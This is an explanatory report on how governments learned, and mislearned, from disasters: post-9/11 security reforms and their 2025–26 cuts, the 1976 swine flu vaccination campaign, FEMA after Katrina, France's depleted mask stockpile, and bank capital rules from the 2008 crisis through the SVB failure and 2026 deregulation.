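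In 2008, Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, well within what American regulators usually accept, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. Both estimates depend on how many attacks there would otherwise have been, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Congress got far more for its money from the doors.

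The value of information sharing is harder to measure. The House Intelligence Committee judges that sharing has greatly improved. Former intelligence officials interviewed for *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) agree that the country has become better at disrupting plots, but say it is still struggling with the drawbacks. One drawback was that the country neglected other dangers. According to the committee, efforts to catch foreign spies did not keep up with the threat for two decades while terrorism took priority. Chinese hackers later spent years inside American telephone networks and other infrastructure before the government detected them. The committee compares the country's defences against espionage today with its defences against terrorism before 2001.

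The government seems to have learned partly the wrong lesson. Better sharing of intelligence was a sound response to what had failed, but the government applied it mainly to the kind of enemy that had just attacked. The focus on terrorism had already weakened emergency management by the time Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Atlantic Council (2020) urged DHS to concentrate on disease, cyberattacks and other nonmilitary threats.

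The response also deprived people of their liberty. During the investigation into the attacks, the authorities detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticized how long they were held and how guards treated some of them. The military has held about 800 people at Guantanamo Bay since 2002, and 15 were still there in September 2026. No Guantanamo detainee has stood trial for the attacks.

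Surveillance reached many more people. Under a section of the Patriot Act, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, a programme that remained secret until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body created on the Commission's recommendation, examined the programme the next year. It found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The board did, however, find the separate surveillance that had exposed Zazi valuable.

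### Why the agencies lasted

Doubts about the new bodies' value did little to shrink them before 2025. This is partly because an official who relaxes a security rule gets little thanks, but will take much of the blame if an attack follows. After the attempted shoe bombing, the TSA began asking some passengers to remove their shoes. In 2006 it made this a general requirement, which lasted almost nineteen years.

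Airport screening also has the advantage of being more visible than most disaster prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on preparedness, perhaps because they never noticed it. More than two million people a day see the TSA's screening, and passengers pay part of the agency's cost through a fee on every ticket.

The legal form of each measure also affected whether it lasted. Congress made the TSA, DHS and the intelligence director's office permanent, so they continue unless a majority agrees to change them, and the many committees with authority over DHS have reason to protect their share of it. But Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers, which forced regular debates where members could demand changes. It ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and let the provision used to justify it lapse in 2020.

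DHS also took on cybersecurity and election security, and during the COVID-19 pandemic Congress told the intelligence office's centre on weapons of mass destruction to watch for dangerous diseases. Such adaptation can be a sign of learning, because it uses existing staff against new threats, but it can also keep an organization going after its original purpose has become less important.

### What the government cut and kept in 2025 and 2026

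In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40%. She called it bloated, as people in both parties had for years. The Commission had wanted a small coordinating staff, so the cuts don't by themselves show that the office's original purpose has been forgotten. The House Intelligence Committee supports a leaner office but has expressed concern that the cuts may harm its core work of coordinating the agencies.

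Some of the cuts are harder to defend. Congress had asked one centre to watch for diseases, a lesson from COVID-19, but within a few years the office greatly reduced the centre and moved its work elsewhere, on the grounds that global health was outside its core mission. The office also abolished its Strategic Futures Group, which wrote long-range forecasts. The Commission had wanted imagination to be a routine part of intelligence work, and this was one of the few groups with that job.

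Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within DHS in 2018 to help protect computer networks and services such as power and water. In 2025 the agency lost about a third of its staff. The Trump administration said the agency had strayed from its mission into policing misinformation. The cuts came soon after the discovery of the Chinese intrusions, when the agency's main work was plainly needed.

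The privacy board, the 9/11 Commission's check on the new powers, has been among the least durable of the Commission's proposals. It had no members from 2008 to 2012. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum, so it could no longer issue formal reports as a board.

Congress meanwhile failed to renew the best-known of those powers, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages with Americans. More than 60% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on it. Members of both parties were reluctant to renew the law without changes because FBI staff had broken the rules on searching this data. The law expired in April 2026, but the surveillance could continue because the court that supervises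 it had approved the programme until March 2027.

In May 2025, the government began requiring airport passengers to show identity documents that meet federal standards. The Commission had recommended such standards in 2004 and Congress had enacted them in 2005, but the government repeatedly postponed the original 2008 deadline. In July 2025, it let passengers keep their shoes on during screening, saying that newer equipment and other layers of security made removing them unnecessary.

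DHS as a whole grew, but for a different purpose. In 2025 Congress gave it about $165 billion in additional multiyear funding, most of it for border and immigration enforcement. Rosenzweig's *The Changing Face of the Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes a shift "from hunting al-Qaeda to hunting immigrants". An essay in the Lawfare series traces today's automated immigration enforcement to data systems the government built for security after 9/11.

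Former secretaries of homeland security disagree about how well the department has worked. Johnson (2026), in *Homeland Security 25 Years Later*, calls the department outdated and flawed from the start, and wants to rebuild it. In Pazzanese's (2026) interview, *Has Homeland Security kept up with its mission?*, another former secretary believes the country is safer than before 9/11 and the department has largely kept up with new threats. The argument is also partisan. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *25 years later, President Trump has discarded the lessons of 9/11* (2026) blames the president, whereas members of both parties on the intelligence committee found that the main reforms had survived and mostly worked.

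The change of purpose will make the department's record harder to judge. Border officials used to encounter hundreds of people on the terrorist watchlist each year, but the number has recently risen into the thousands. The House Intelligence Committee thinks the most likely reason is that the government designated several drug cartels as terrorist organizations in 2025. The count once gave a rough idea of how many suspected terrorists were trying to enter the country, but it now includes people linked to the drug trade.

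## Preparing for the last disaster: swine flu, Hurricane Katrina and French face masks

Governments often have to base reforms on little evidence, because large disasters are rare and seldom repeat themselves. In 1976 American officials feared that swine flu would become another 1918 influenza, and they vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in response to 9/11, an attack unlike any before or since. The Federal Emergency Management Agency joined the new department, which focused on terrorism, in 2003 and struggled to respond to Hurricane Katrina two years later. After France bought far more influenza vaccine than it used in 2009, its mask stocks shrank, and in 2020 it ran short of masks. The evidence that governments learned the wrong lesson is stronger in some of these cases than in others, although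 people often cite all three as examples.

### Why one event is a poor teacher

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn from rare events, which is hard because they have so little experience to go on. A hospital that treats thousands of similar patients can see which practices lead to good results, but a government that has been through one disaster has seen only one of many possible outcomes. If an official ignores a virus that has a one in ten chance of causing a pandemic, nine times out of ten nothing will happen and the official will look wise, but the same decision will look reckless if the pandemic comes.

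A disaster also has hundreds of details, and only a few of them caused the harm. Investigators could compare many similar disasters to check whether the harm still occurs when a particular detail is missing, but with only one disaster they have to rely on judgment. People easily mistake the most vivid details for the most important.

*How can health systems sustain lessons drawn from emergency contexts?* describes an influential theory by Barbara Levitt and James March, in which organizations interpret an experience, turn it into a routine and then evaluate the results.

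The study adds that organizations usually need a favourable evaluation before people will agree to change course. After a rare disaster, the evaluation may be decades away, so a mistaken routine can last a long time. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* describes a related bias that March identified with Daniel Levinthal, in which people notice feedback more when it is close to them in time and place. The savings from a smaller stockpile appear in this year's budget, while the shortage may come ten years later under another minister.

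### The pandemic that did not come

In January 1976 influenza spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Tests showed that he and three others had swine flu, which had rarely infected people since the 1920s. Investigators eventually found 13 men who had fallen ill with it, and signs that it had infected up to 500. They found no spread between people anywhere else.

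Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response from files and interviews. Officials had earlier pandemics in mind. In 1918 a related virus had killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. In 1957 and 1968 the country had done badly at vaccinating people in time, and health officials had been holding workshops since 1971 on how to do better.

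The dates of past pandemics also seemed to form a pattern. On the day government scientists identified the Fort Dix virus, the New York Times published an article by Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist. Kilbourne wrote that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, and warned that another was due soon. Two equal intervals are very weak evidence of a cycle. Apart from a mild outbreak that began in 1977, the next influenza pandemic came in 2009.

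On 10 March the experts who advised the CDC on vaccines met to discuss the virus. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they regarded these figures as personal guesses and did not discuss them. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence should make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered.

Officials' descriptions of the danger then grew more alarming. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo warning of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioning the deaths of 1918. He treated making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision that the government had to make within two weeks. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year, although no new evidence had appeared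 since the experts met five days earlier.

Mathews later explained that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to justify the money. Several officials and scientists already wanted to show the country what preventive medicine could do, and they saw the programme as a chance to do it. President Ford's advisers warned him that he had nothing to gain politically, but one of them thought Sencer's memo would leak if Ford refused. On 24 March Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

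Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died in Pittsburgh after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official replied that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a shot. The CDC had expected such coincidences but had not prepared the public for them.

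The next alarm was better founded. In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in vaccinated patients. Vaccination seemed to make the syndrome about eleven times as likely, although the risk was still about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. With no pandemic in sight, the government suspended the programme on 16 December. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as any earlier American influenza campaign. At those rates, about 380 of those vaccinated would have developed the syndrome and 20 would have died.

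Sencer lost his job, and the programme became a standard warning against overreaction. A writer in The Hedgehog Review (2020) recalled it as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum at Harvard's school of government. When another swine flu spread in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) used the 1976 programme to show how hard it is for a president to avoid both neglect and needless treatment. But the failure of 1976 is itself a single event, and an official who learned from it only to wait for more evidence would have made a serious mistake in January 2020.

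### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA, which coordinates federal disaster relief, had improved a great deal in the 1990s. James Lee Witt, a former state emergency manager, took over a demoralized agency in 1993, moved it away from Cold War civil defence and promoted measures to limit damage from natural disasters. Birkland considers this period the peak of FEMA's prestige and morale.

After 9/11 the government concluded that emergencies needed more direction from Washington and that local crews needed equipment for terrorist attacks. FEMA joined DHS in 2003, and another part of the department took over its preparedness work. Federal grants paid for equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Because politicians spread this money widely, some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington had too little. DHS also wrote a new National Response Plan, which was only months old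 when Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005.

Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people across the region. Thousands waited there for days without enough food or water. Birkland sees the confused response as a predictable result of the changes after 9/11. In a disaster, local officials, charities and volunteers improvise, and federal agencies do best by supporting them. The new system was instead designed around orders from the top, and it gave vague terrorist threats priority over hurricanes that were certain to come.

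Other explanations account for much of the disaster. Most of the flooding occurred because levees and floodwalls designed by the Army Corps of Engineers failed, some of them before the water reached the top. FEMA's place in the government had no effect on their strength, but their failure does not explain why relief was so slow. Local government was also at fault, since Mayor Ray Nagin and his staff did not carry out the city's existing emergency plan. The Bush administration argued that the storm would have overwhelmed any response, and Birkland accepts that even the FEMA of the 1990s might have failed.

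FEMA had also begun to decline before 9/11, with the end of Project Impact. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA during Katrina, had little experience of emergency management before he joined the agency in 2001. These problems came from neglect and poor appointments, and might have weakened FEMA even if it had stayed independent.

Two comparisons suggest that the move into DHS was not enough to cause the failure. The Coast Guard joined the same department in 2003 and rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. In 2004, with FEMA already inside DHS, four hurricanes hit Florida in about six weeks without a similar breakdown. However, Florida had an experienced state agency, and none of those storms flooded a large city. FEMA was also still preparing for hurricanes. In July 2004 it paid for an exercise that simulated a storm flooding New Orleans, but officials had not finished the resulting plans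 when Katrina hit.

The focus on terrorism therefore probably made federal relief slower and more confused, but it did not cause the flood. Congress accepted part of this criticism in 2006, when it returned the preparedness work to FEMA but left the agency inside DHS.

### France's vaccine and its masks

After bird flu spread in 2005, France planned to store a billion surgical masks, mainly for patients and their households, and a billion FFP2 respirators, the European counterpart of the N95, for exposed workers. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the report of a Senate inquiry, describes how the government also signed contracts with French factories. Xavier Bertrand, then the health minister, told the inquiry that his Chinese counterpart had warned him that China would supply itself first in an epidemic.

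When swine flu arrived in 2009, France ordered 94 million vaccine doses for about 65 million people, expecting each person to need two. One dose proved enough for most people, the disease was mostly mild, and fewer than one person in ten got vaccinated. In January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses, and critics accused it of wasting money and exaggerating the danger. Most of the respirators had gone unused too, and recipients kept only 48 million of the 180 million the government had handed out.

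The two parliamentary inquiries give these approximate figures for the usable stock in the following years:

| Year | FFP2 respirators | Surgical masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 700 million | 1 billion |
| 2013 | 380 million | 730–760 million |
| 2016 | 0.7 million | 750 million |
| End of 2019 | almost none | 100 million |

The respirators disappeared because they expired and nobody replaced them. In 2011 an expert council recommended them for fewer occupations but still wanted the state to keep a stock. Early in 2012 the health ministry decided to buy no more until 2014, citing this advice, the large stock and the low use in 2009. It bought none until January 2020.

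In 2013 the national security secretariat added to the confusion by issuing guidance that employers should decide whether to store masks for their workers. Health officials took this to include hospitals. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, two former heads of the secretariat said the guidance was never meant to cover health workers, though a third disagreed. Private hospitals, family doctors and pharmacists said nobody had told them about their new responsibility. The government did not check whether they had any masks.

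The surgical masks officially remained usable for longer. François Bourdillon, who took charge of the stock in 2016 as head of the national public health agency, told the Assemblée nationale that some of them dated from 2002 or 2003. Europe had introduced a stricter standard in 2014, but officials did not get test results until September 2018. Most of the samples failed, and the health ministry condemned 613 million masks. That same month, Bourdillon wrote to the ministry recommending a stock of about a billion, according to a question put to the health minister's predecessor at the Assemblée nationale.

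 The ministry ordered far fewer. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the order at 100 million in the summer of 2019.

When COVID-19 arrived, health workers went without proper protection for weeks. The government eventually ordered about four billion masks, paying up to 30 times the usual price for some. It still had about 360 million of the condemned surgical masks, partly because a factory fire near the incinerator had interrupted their destruction. Marisol Touraine, a former health minister, told the Senate inquiry that tests in April 2020 found they still filtered almost as well as when new.

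Embarrassment over the vaccine explains less of this than the popular account implies. France kept buying surgical masks until 2013 and still had more than 700 million in 2017. The Assemblée nationale blames a false sense of security after 2009, a wish to save money, and the government's focus on terrorism from 2015. Deroche and colleagues also suspect that officials stretched the guidance of 2011 and 2013 to justify savings. Bourdillon thought many of those involved did not believe in masks for the general public. The clearest wrong lesson concerns the respirators, because low use in a mild pandemic was a poor guide to how many a severe one would require. The surgical masks mostly decayed in storage while officials took four years to test them.

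### Was it a wrong lesson or an unneeded precaution?

The absence of a disaster does not show that preparing for it was a mistake. Suppose one expert in 1976 had put the chance of a pandemic at 2% and another at 20%. The winter that followed, which had no pandemic, was 98% likely on the first estimate and 80% likely on the second. That is a ratio of only about 1.2, so the outcome was weak evidence about which expert was right.

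Even a very small chance of a severe pandemic could have justified vaccination. Suppose swine flu had a 2% chance of spreading widely and, if it did, a 2% chance of being as severe as Mathews feared, with a million deaths. The combined chance is 1 in 2,500, so the expected toll is 400 deaths. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 107 deaths at the rate later estimated for Guillain-Barré. On these figures, a vaccine that prevented half of the expected deaths would still have prevented more deaths than it caused. The estimate is very rough, and nobody in March knew about the side effect. The chance of a pandemic had also fallen by October, after seven more months with hardly any sign of the virus.

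Neustadt and Fineberg criticize officials more for how they made decisions than for fearing a pandemic. In their book's chapter *Reflections*, they argue that the government should have separated making the vaccine from using it. Manufacturers needed a quick decision because they grew the vaccine in eggs, but mass vaccination could wait. Officials should also have written down their assumptions and stated what evidence would change their minds. For example, they could have agreed to start vaccinating after a second outbreak of a certain size.

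Sencer's staff had considered waiting but rejected it because vaccination takes about two weeks to produce immunity, influenza makes people ill within days, and air travellers could spread it across the country before the states were ready. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of another outbreak, but a severe pandemic could have killed many people in that time. Waiting was therefore a gamble too, but it would have kept much of the vaccine's benefit without exposing 40 million people to an unknown risk.

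By the same standard, ordering vaccine early in 2009 was reasonable, because France had to commit before anyone knew how severe the disease would be or how many doses people would need. Letting the respirators run out was harder to defend even then, because the government's own experts had advised keeping some. American disaster specialists had also warned after 9/11 that concern about terrorism might crowd out other hazards. Both warnings came before the next disaster, from people who knew about the whole range of possible events, and they deserved more weight than a conclusion drawn from the latest one.

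Unneeded precautions can still do harm. *Reflections* argues that the swine flu programme damaged the CDC's reputation for being above politics, and that people might dismiss its next warning as another false alarm. Sencer concentrated on the worst case and gave little thought to what would happen to the agency if no pandemic came, which was more likely.

### Preparing for a class of events

A government can prepare for a whole class of disasters rather than a repeat of the last one. American emergency managers call this the "all-hazards" approach. Evacuation plans, warning systems and trained crews are useful whether the disaster is an earthquake, a flood or a bombing. The Assemblée nationale similarly recommended a general pandemic plan, because France, like Britain, had planned mainly for influenza.

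How well this works depends on what the next disaster is. Suppose specific preparation prevents 80% of the harm from one kind of disaster and none from any other, while general preparation costs the same and prevents 20% of the harm from every kind. If all disasters are equally harmful, specific preparation is better only if the next one has more than a one in four chance of being that kind. A coastal city that floods every few years should therefore build flood defences, but a country that has just suffered a very unusual attack has less reason to concentrate on preparing for another like it.

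General preparation also has practical limits. A vaccine has to match a particular virus, so doctors cannot learn from a general plan which vaccine to make. Broad plans can be so vague that it is hard to tell whether anyone has prepared at all. They can also narrow to one kind of danger while still being called general. Birkland observes that after 9/11 the government applied a homeland security framework to all hazards, when emergency managers had wanted one that started from the dangers their own communities faced. Officials can also follow a plan too closely. Inside Story reports that two Canadian doctors considered the response to swine flu in 2009 excessive and blamed the WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans".

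Masks are useful against many respiratory diseases, but someone has to keep paying for them. France's expert council suggested in 2011 that hospitals use the older masks in ordinary care while the state bought new ones, so that the whole stock would not expire at once. One former director general of health wanted to keep a billion masks this way and replace 100 million a year. Each mask would then spend about ten years in storage, so the plan would work only if masks lasted that long and hospitals needed 100 million a year.

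The health ministry moved towards a cheaper arrangement, in which a small stock would cover the first weeks of a crisis and manufacturers would then supply more. This can work if only one country has an emergency, but in a pandemic every country wants masks at the same time, as the Chinese minister had warned Bertrand more than a decade earlier.

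## Bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008 many large banks had little money of their own and borrowed much of the rest for days or weeks at a time, expecting lenders to renew the loans. When American house prices fell, many lenders refused, and governments in the United States and Europe had to rescue the banks.

Governments rewrote bank rules after the 2008 crisis, and large banks can now absorb much bigger losses than they could then. But American regulators have been loosening those rules since 2018, and three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened in 2023.

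### What failed in 2008

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. It belongs to the shareholders, who bear the first losses. At the end of 2007 Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had about $31 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of its assets would have made it insolvent.

Lehman and its rivals also relied on short-term loans, many of which lenders could refuse to renew the next morning. This exposed the firms to the kind of run that ordinary banks face when depositors panic, but without deposit insurance to calm the lenders.

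Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a debt, and they spread the danger between firms. The insurance company AIG had used them to insure hundreds of billions of dollars of other firms' investments, and it did not have enough money to pay when mortgage investments collapsed. Firms had made these contracts privately, so few people knew who would lose money if AIG failed.

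Some firms were so large and so connected to others that governments were afraid to let them fail. Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 set off a panic, and the US government rescued AIG the next day. In October Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. Such rescues do lasting harm, because people who expect the government to save a large bank will lend to it at low interest rates no matter how much risk it takes.

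### How a small loss can ruin a bank

Suppose two banks each have $100 of assets. The first funded them with $97 of deposits and other debt and $3 of capital, and the second with $90 of debt and $10 of capital.

| | Bank with $3 of capital | Bank with $10 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital after its assets lose 2% | $1 | $8 |
| Capital after its assets lose 4% | -$1 (insolvent) | $6 |

Even the 2% loss could ruin the first bank. It would have $1 of capital left against $98 of assets. To restore capital to 3% of assets without raising new money, it would have to sell about two-thirds of its assets and use the proceeds to repay debt. If many banks do this at once, prices fall and all of them lose more.

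The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, which is 3% for the first bank and 10% for the second. Regulators also use risk-weighted ratios, which count safe assets less. If each bank holds $40 of government bonds with a weight of zero and $60 of business loans with a weight of 100%, each has $60 of risk-weighted assets. The first bank's $3 of capital is 5% of that amount, and the second bank's $10 is almost 17%.

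The risk-weighted capital ratio is more precise than the leverage ratio, but a bank can exploit it by buying assets that are riskier than their weights imply. The leverage ratio is harder to exploit but treats a government bond like a loan to a struggling company. *Courting Crisis*, an essay by Kress and two other finance scholars, argues that each ratio makes up for the other's weakness.

### What governments repaired

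In 2010 the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial centres negotiate common standards, agreed on the Basel III rules. These raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. They also added a further buffer of 2.5%, and a surcharge for the largest banks. Banks also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

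The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Under this law, the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, runs regular stress tests, which estimate how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could fail without a public rescue.

Most standard derivatives now go through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller, collects collateral from both, and pays if one of them defaults. This would have exposed AIG's shortage of money much earlier, but it also makes the clearing houses too important to fail. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because lenders had sold millions of people mortgages they could not repay.

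By the Fed's figures, common equity at the large banks in its stress tests rose from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets at the start of 2009 to about 12.5% by 2017. Kress puts the recent figure at 13.4%. But some of this protection weakened even though the leverage rule stayed the same. Among the eight largest American banks, the leverage ratio peaked at 7% in 2016 and then fell to about 6%, mostly before the pandemic, because the banks grew faster than their capital.

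### The 2018 law and the shock of March 2020

Dodd-Frank applied its stricter rules to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that this treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and let the Fed decide which rules to keep for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion.

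The Fed used this discretion in 2019 to sort large banks into four categories. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, banks in the lowest category no longer had to meet the main liquidity rules and took a stress test every two years instead of every year.

The first large shock after these changes began outside the banks in March 2020. As the pandemic spread, investors around the world rushed to raise cash and sold even US Treasury bonds, which are usually among the easiest assets to sell. Hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money had to sell quickly. The Fed bought about $1 trillion of the bonds within a month. It also supported money market funds, which invest people's cash in short-term debt and which the government had already rescued in 2008.

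During the COVID-19 pandemic, the large banks lent to companies that drew on their credit lines, and none of them failed. This is encouraging evidence for the capital rules, but the government also gave households and businesses trillions of dollars, which prevented many of the loan defaults that would have tested the banks' capital.

Some of the risk has moved to firms that Basel III does not cover. Funds, insurers and other nonbanks now hold about half of the world's financial assets, and many of them borrow from banks, so their losses can still hurt banks.

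### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups, and its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year on $100 is worth about $80 once similar new bonds pay $4.

By the end of 2022 SVB had about $16 billion of capital and about $15 billion of losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers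 expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve published its own review seven weeks later. According to its *Key Takeaways*, the bank's managers had failed to control its risks and had removed protection against rising interest rates to improve short-term profits. Supervisors had rated the bank's liquidity as strong from 2017 to 2021. In three consecutive annual examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

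The review also blamed the changes that followed the 2018 law. SVB had faced lower capital and liquidity requirements, and supervisors had become slower to act because the Fed's leaders wanted them to burden banks less and gather more proof. The review acknowledged that stricter rules might not have saved the bank.

### Would the old rules have helped?

Russo (2023), the chief Republican economist on a congressional committee, calculated that to survive $142 billion of withdrawals in two days, SVB would have needed twice the liquid assets that the old rule required. This is good evidence that the old rule would not have stopped the run once it started, but it might have helped earlier. In its full review, the Fed estimated that SVB would have been about 9% short of the old requirement in December 2022, which would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on three months before the run.

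More stress tests would probably have helped less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, SVB had never undergone one, but the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that Treasury rates would fall, as they had in 2008. Falling rates would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The Fed was testing banks for another recession like the one in 2008, much as British planners had prepared for influenza.

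In 2026 the Fed commissioned a second review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure from Starling, a consulting firm, because its own staff had produced the first one quickly and with a limited scope. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) summarizes what Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress about the findings. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and it blamed slow committees and divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks. It did not think the 2018 requirement to tailor the rules had made supervision ineffective.

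Both reviews came from people with a stake in the answer. Michael Barr, who led the first, favoured stricter rules and had been in charge of supervision for eight months when SVB failed. Bowman, who commissioned the second, had voted for the 2019 changes. In a June letter, senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed those changes. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes Starling's first report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

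The reviews agree that supervisors saw the danger and acted too slowly. They disagree less about the 2018 law than it seems. Congress left the Fed free to keep strict rules for a bank of SVB's size, so it can be true both that the law contributed little to SVB's failure and that the Fed's 2019 decisions were part of the cause.

### The rescues of 2023

Two days after SVB closed, regulators shut Signature Bank in New York and guaranteed every deposit at both banks, including those above the insurance limit. The Fed offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, even if the bonds were worth much less. First Republic failed on 1 May, and regulators sold it to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank.

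Credit Suisse collapsed in the same month as SVB. Regulators had spent years preparing a resolution plan for the bank, but the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS with public guarantees.

The 2023 failures suggest that higher capital worked better than the plans for letting banks fail. The largest American banks, which faced the strictest rules, were strong enough to attract deposits from customers leaving smaller banks. But the government protected all of SVB's depositors from losses, even though SVB had less than 1% of American banks' assets. If governments will protect every depositor at a bank of that size, they are unlikely to let a much larger one fail in the way its living will describes.

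### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

At first, regulators responded to the failures by proposing stricter rules. In July 2023 they proposed a version of the last part of Basel III that would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, according to Banking Dive. Barr later offered to reduce this to 9%. The proposal failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Fed's governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

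Regulators then changed direction:

| Measure | Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage requirement for the eight largest banks | Cut from 5% to an average of 3.9% | In force since 1 April 2026 |
| Last part of Basel III | One calculation of risk instead of two, with looser terms than the international agreement | Final vote due on 10 December |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | New formula, which would lower their common equity requirements by 3.8% | Final vote due on 10 December |
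| Stress tests | Results averaged over two years, with yearly public comment on the models and scenarios | Final since 30 September 2026 |
| Consumer bureau | Limit on its funding cut by nearly half | Law since July 2025 |

The leverage rule is nominally the largest of these changes. Regulators wanted to make it easier for banks to trade Treasuries, which are safe but count in full towards the leverage ratio. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, objected that the rule lowered capital requirements for the largest groups' banking subsidiaries by $219 billion, or 28%. For the parent companies, the cut was only $13 billion because the risk-weighted rules still required them to keep most of their capital.

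Four months later regulators proposed to relax the risk-weighted rules as well. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, estimated that the new proposals and the stress-test changes would together reduce common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks. He counted more than 20 places where the American version was weaker than the international agreement. For instance, banks can use their own models to measure trading risk. Basel III sets a minimum in case the models understate it, but the American proposal would drop the minimum and use the standard calculation as a maximum. Barr was the only governor to vote against the package. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, reported that the vote on the final rules is due on 10 December.

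The Fed had already finalized its changes to the stress tests by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Publishing the models lets outsiders find errors in them, but it also helps banks arrange their assets to pass.

The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) keep one lesson from 2023. They would phase in, over five years, a requirement that banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count losses on bonds they might sell. But banks could still ignore losses on bonds they say they will hold until maturity, and most of SVB's bonds were in that category.

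Barr reports that the Fed has also cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, even though both reviews of SVB found that supervisors had acted too slowly. Bowman is reorganizing the remaining staff to make responsibility clearer, which might make up for some of the loss.

The consumer bureau has been weakened the most. In 2025 the Trump administration halted much of its work and tried to dismiss most of its roughly 1,700 employees, and their union sued to stop it. Congress left the bureau's legal duties in place that year but cut the funding available for them.

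### Britain, the European Union and Switzerland

Other governments have also relaxed or delayed their rules, though less than the United States. Since 2019 Britain has required its largest banks to separate ordinary banking from riskier trading, and in 2025 it exempted more banks from this requirement. That December the Bank of England lowered its estimate of the capital the banking system needs, from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. Britain also postponed the last part of Basel III until January 2027.

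The European Union applied most of that package in January 2025 but twice postponed the rules on trading, partly because the United States had not adopted them. This supports Barr's fear of a "race to the bottom", in which each government weakens its rules so that its banks can compete.

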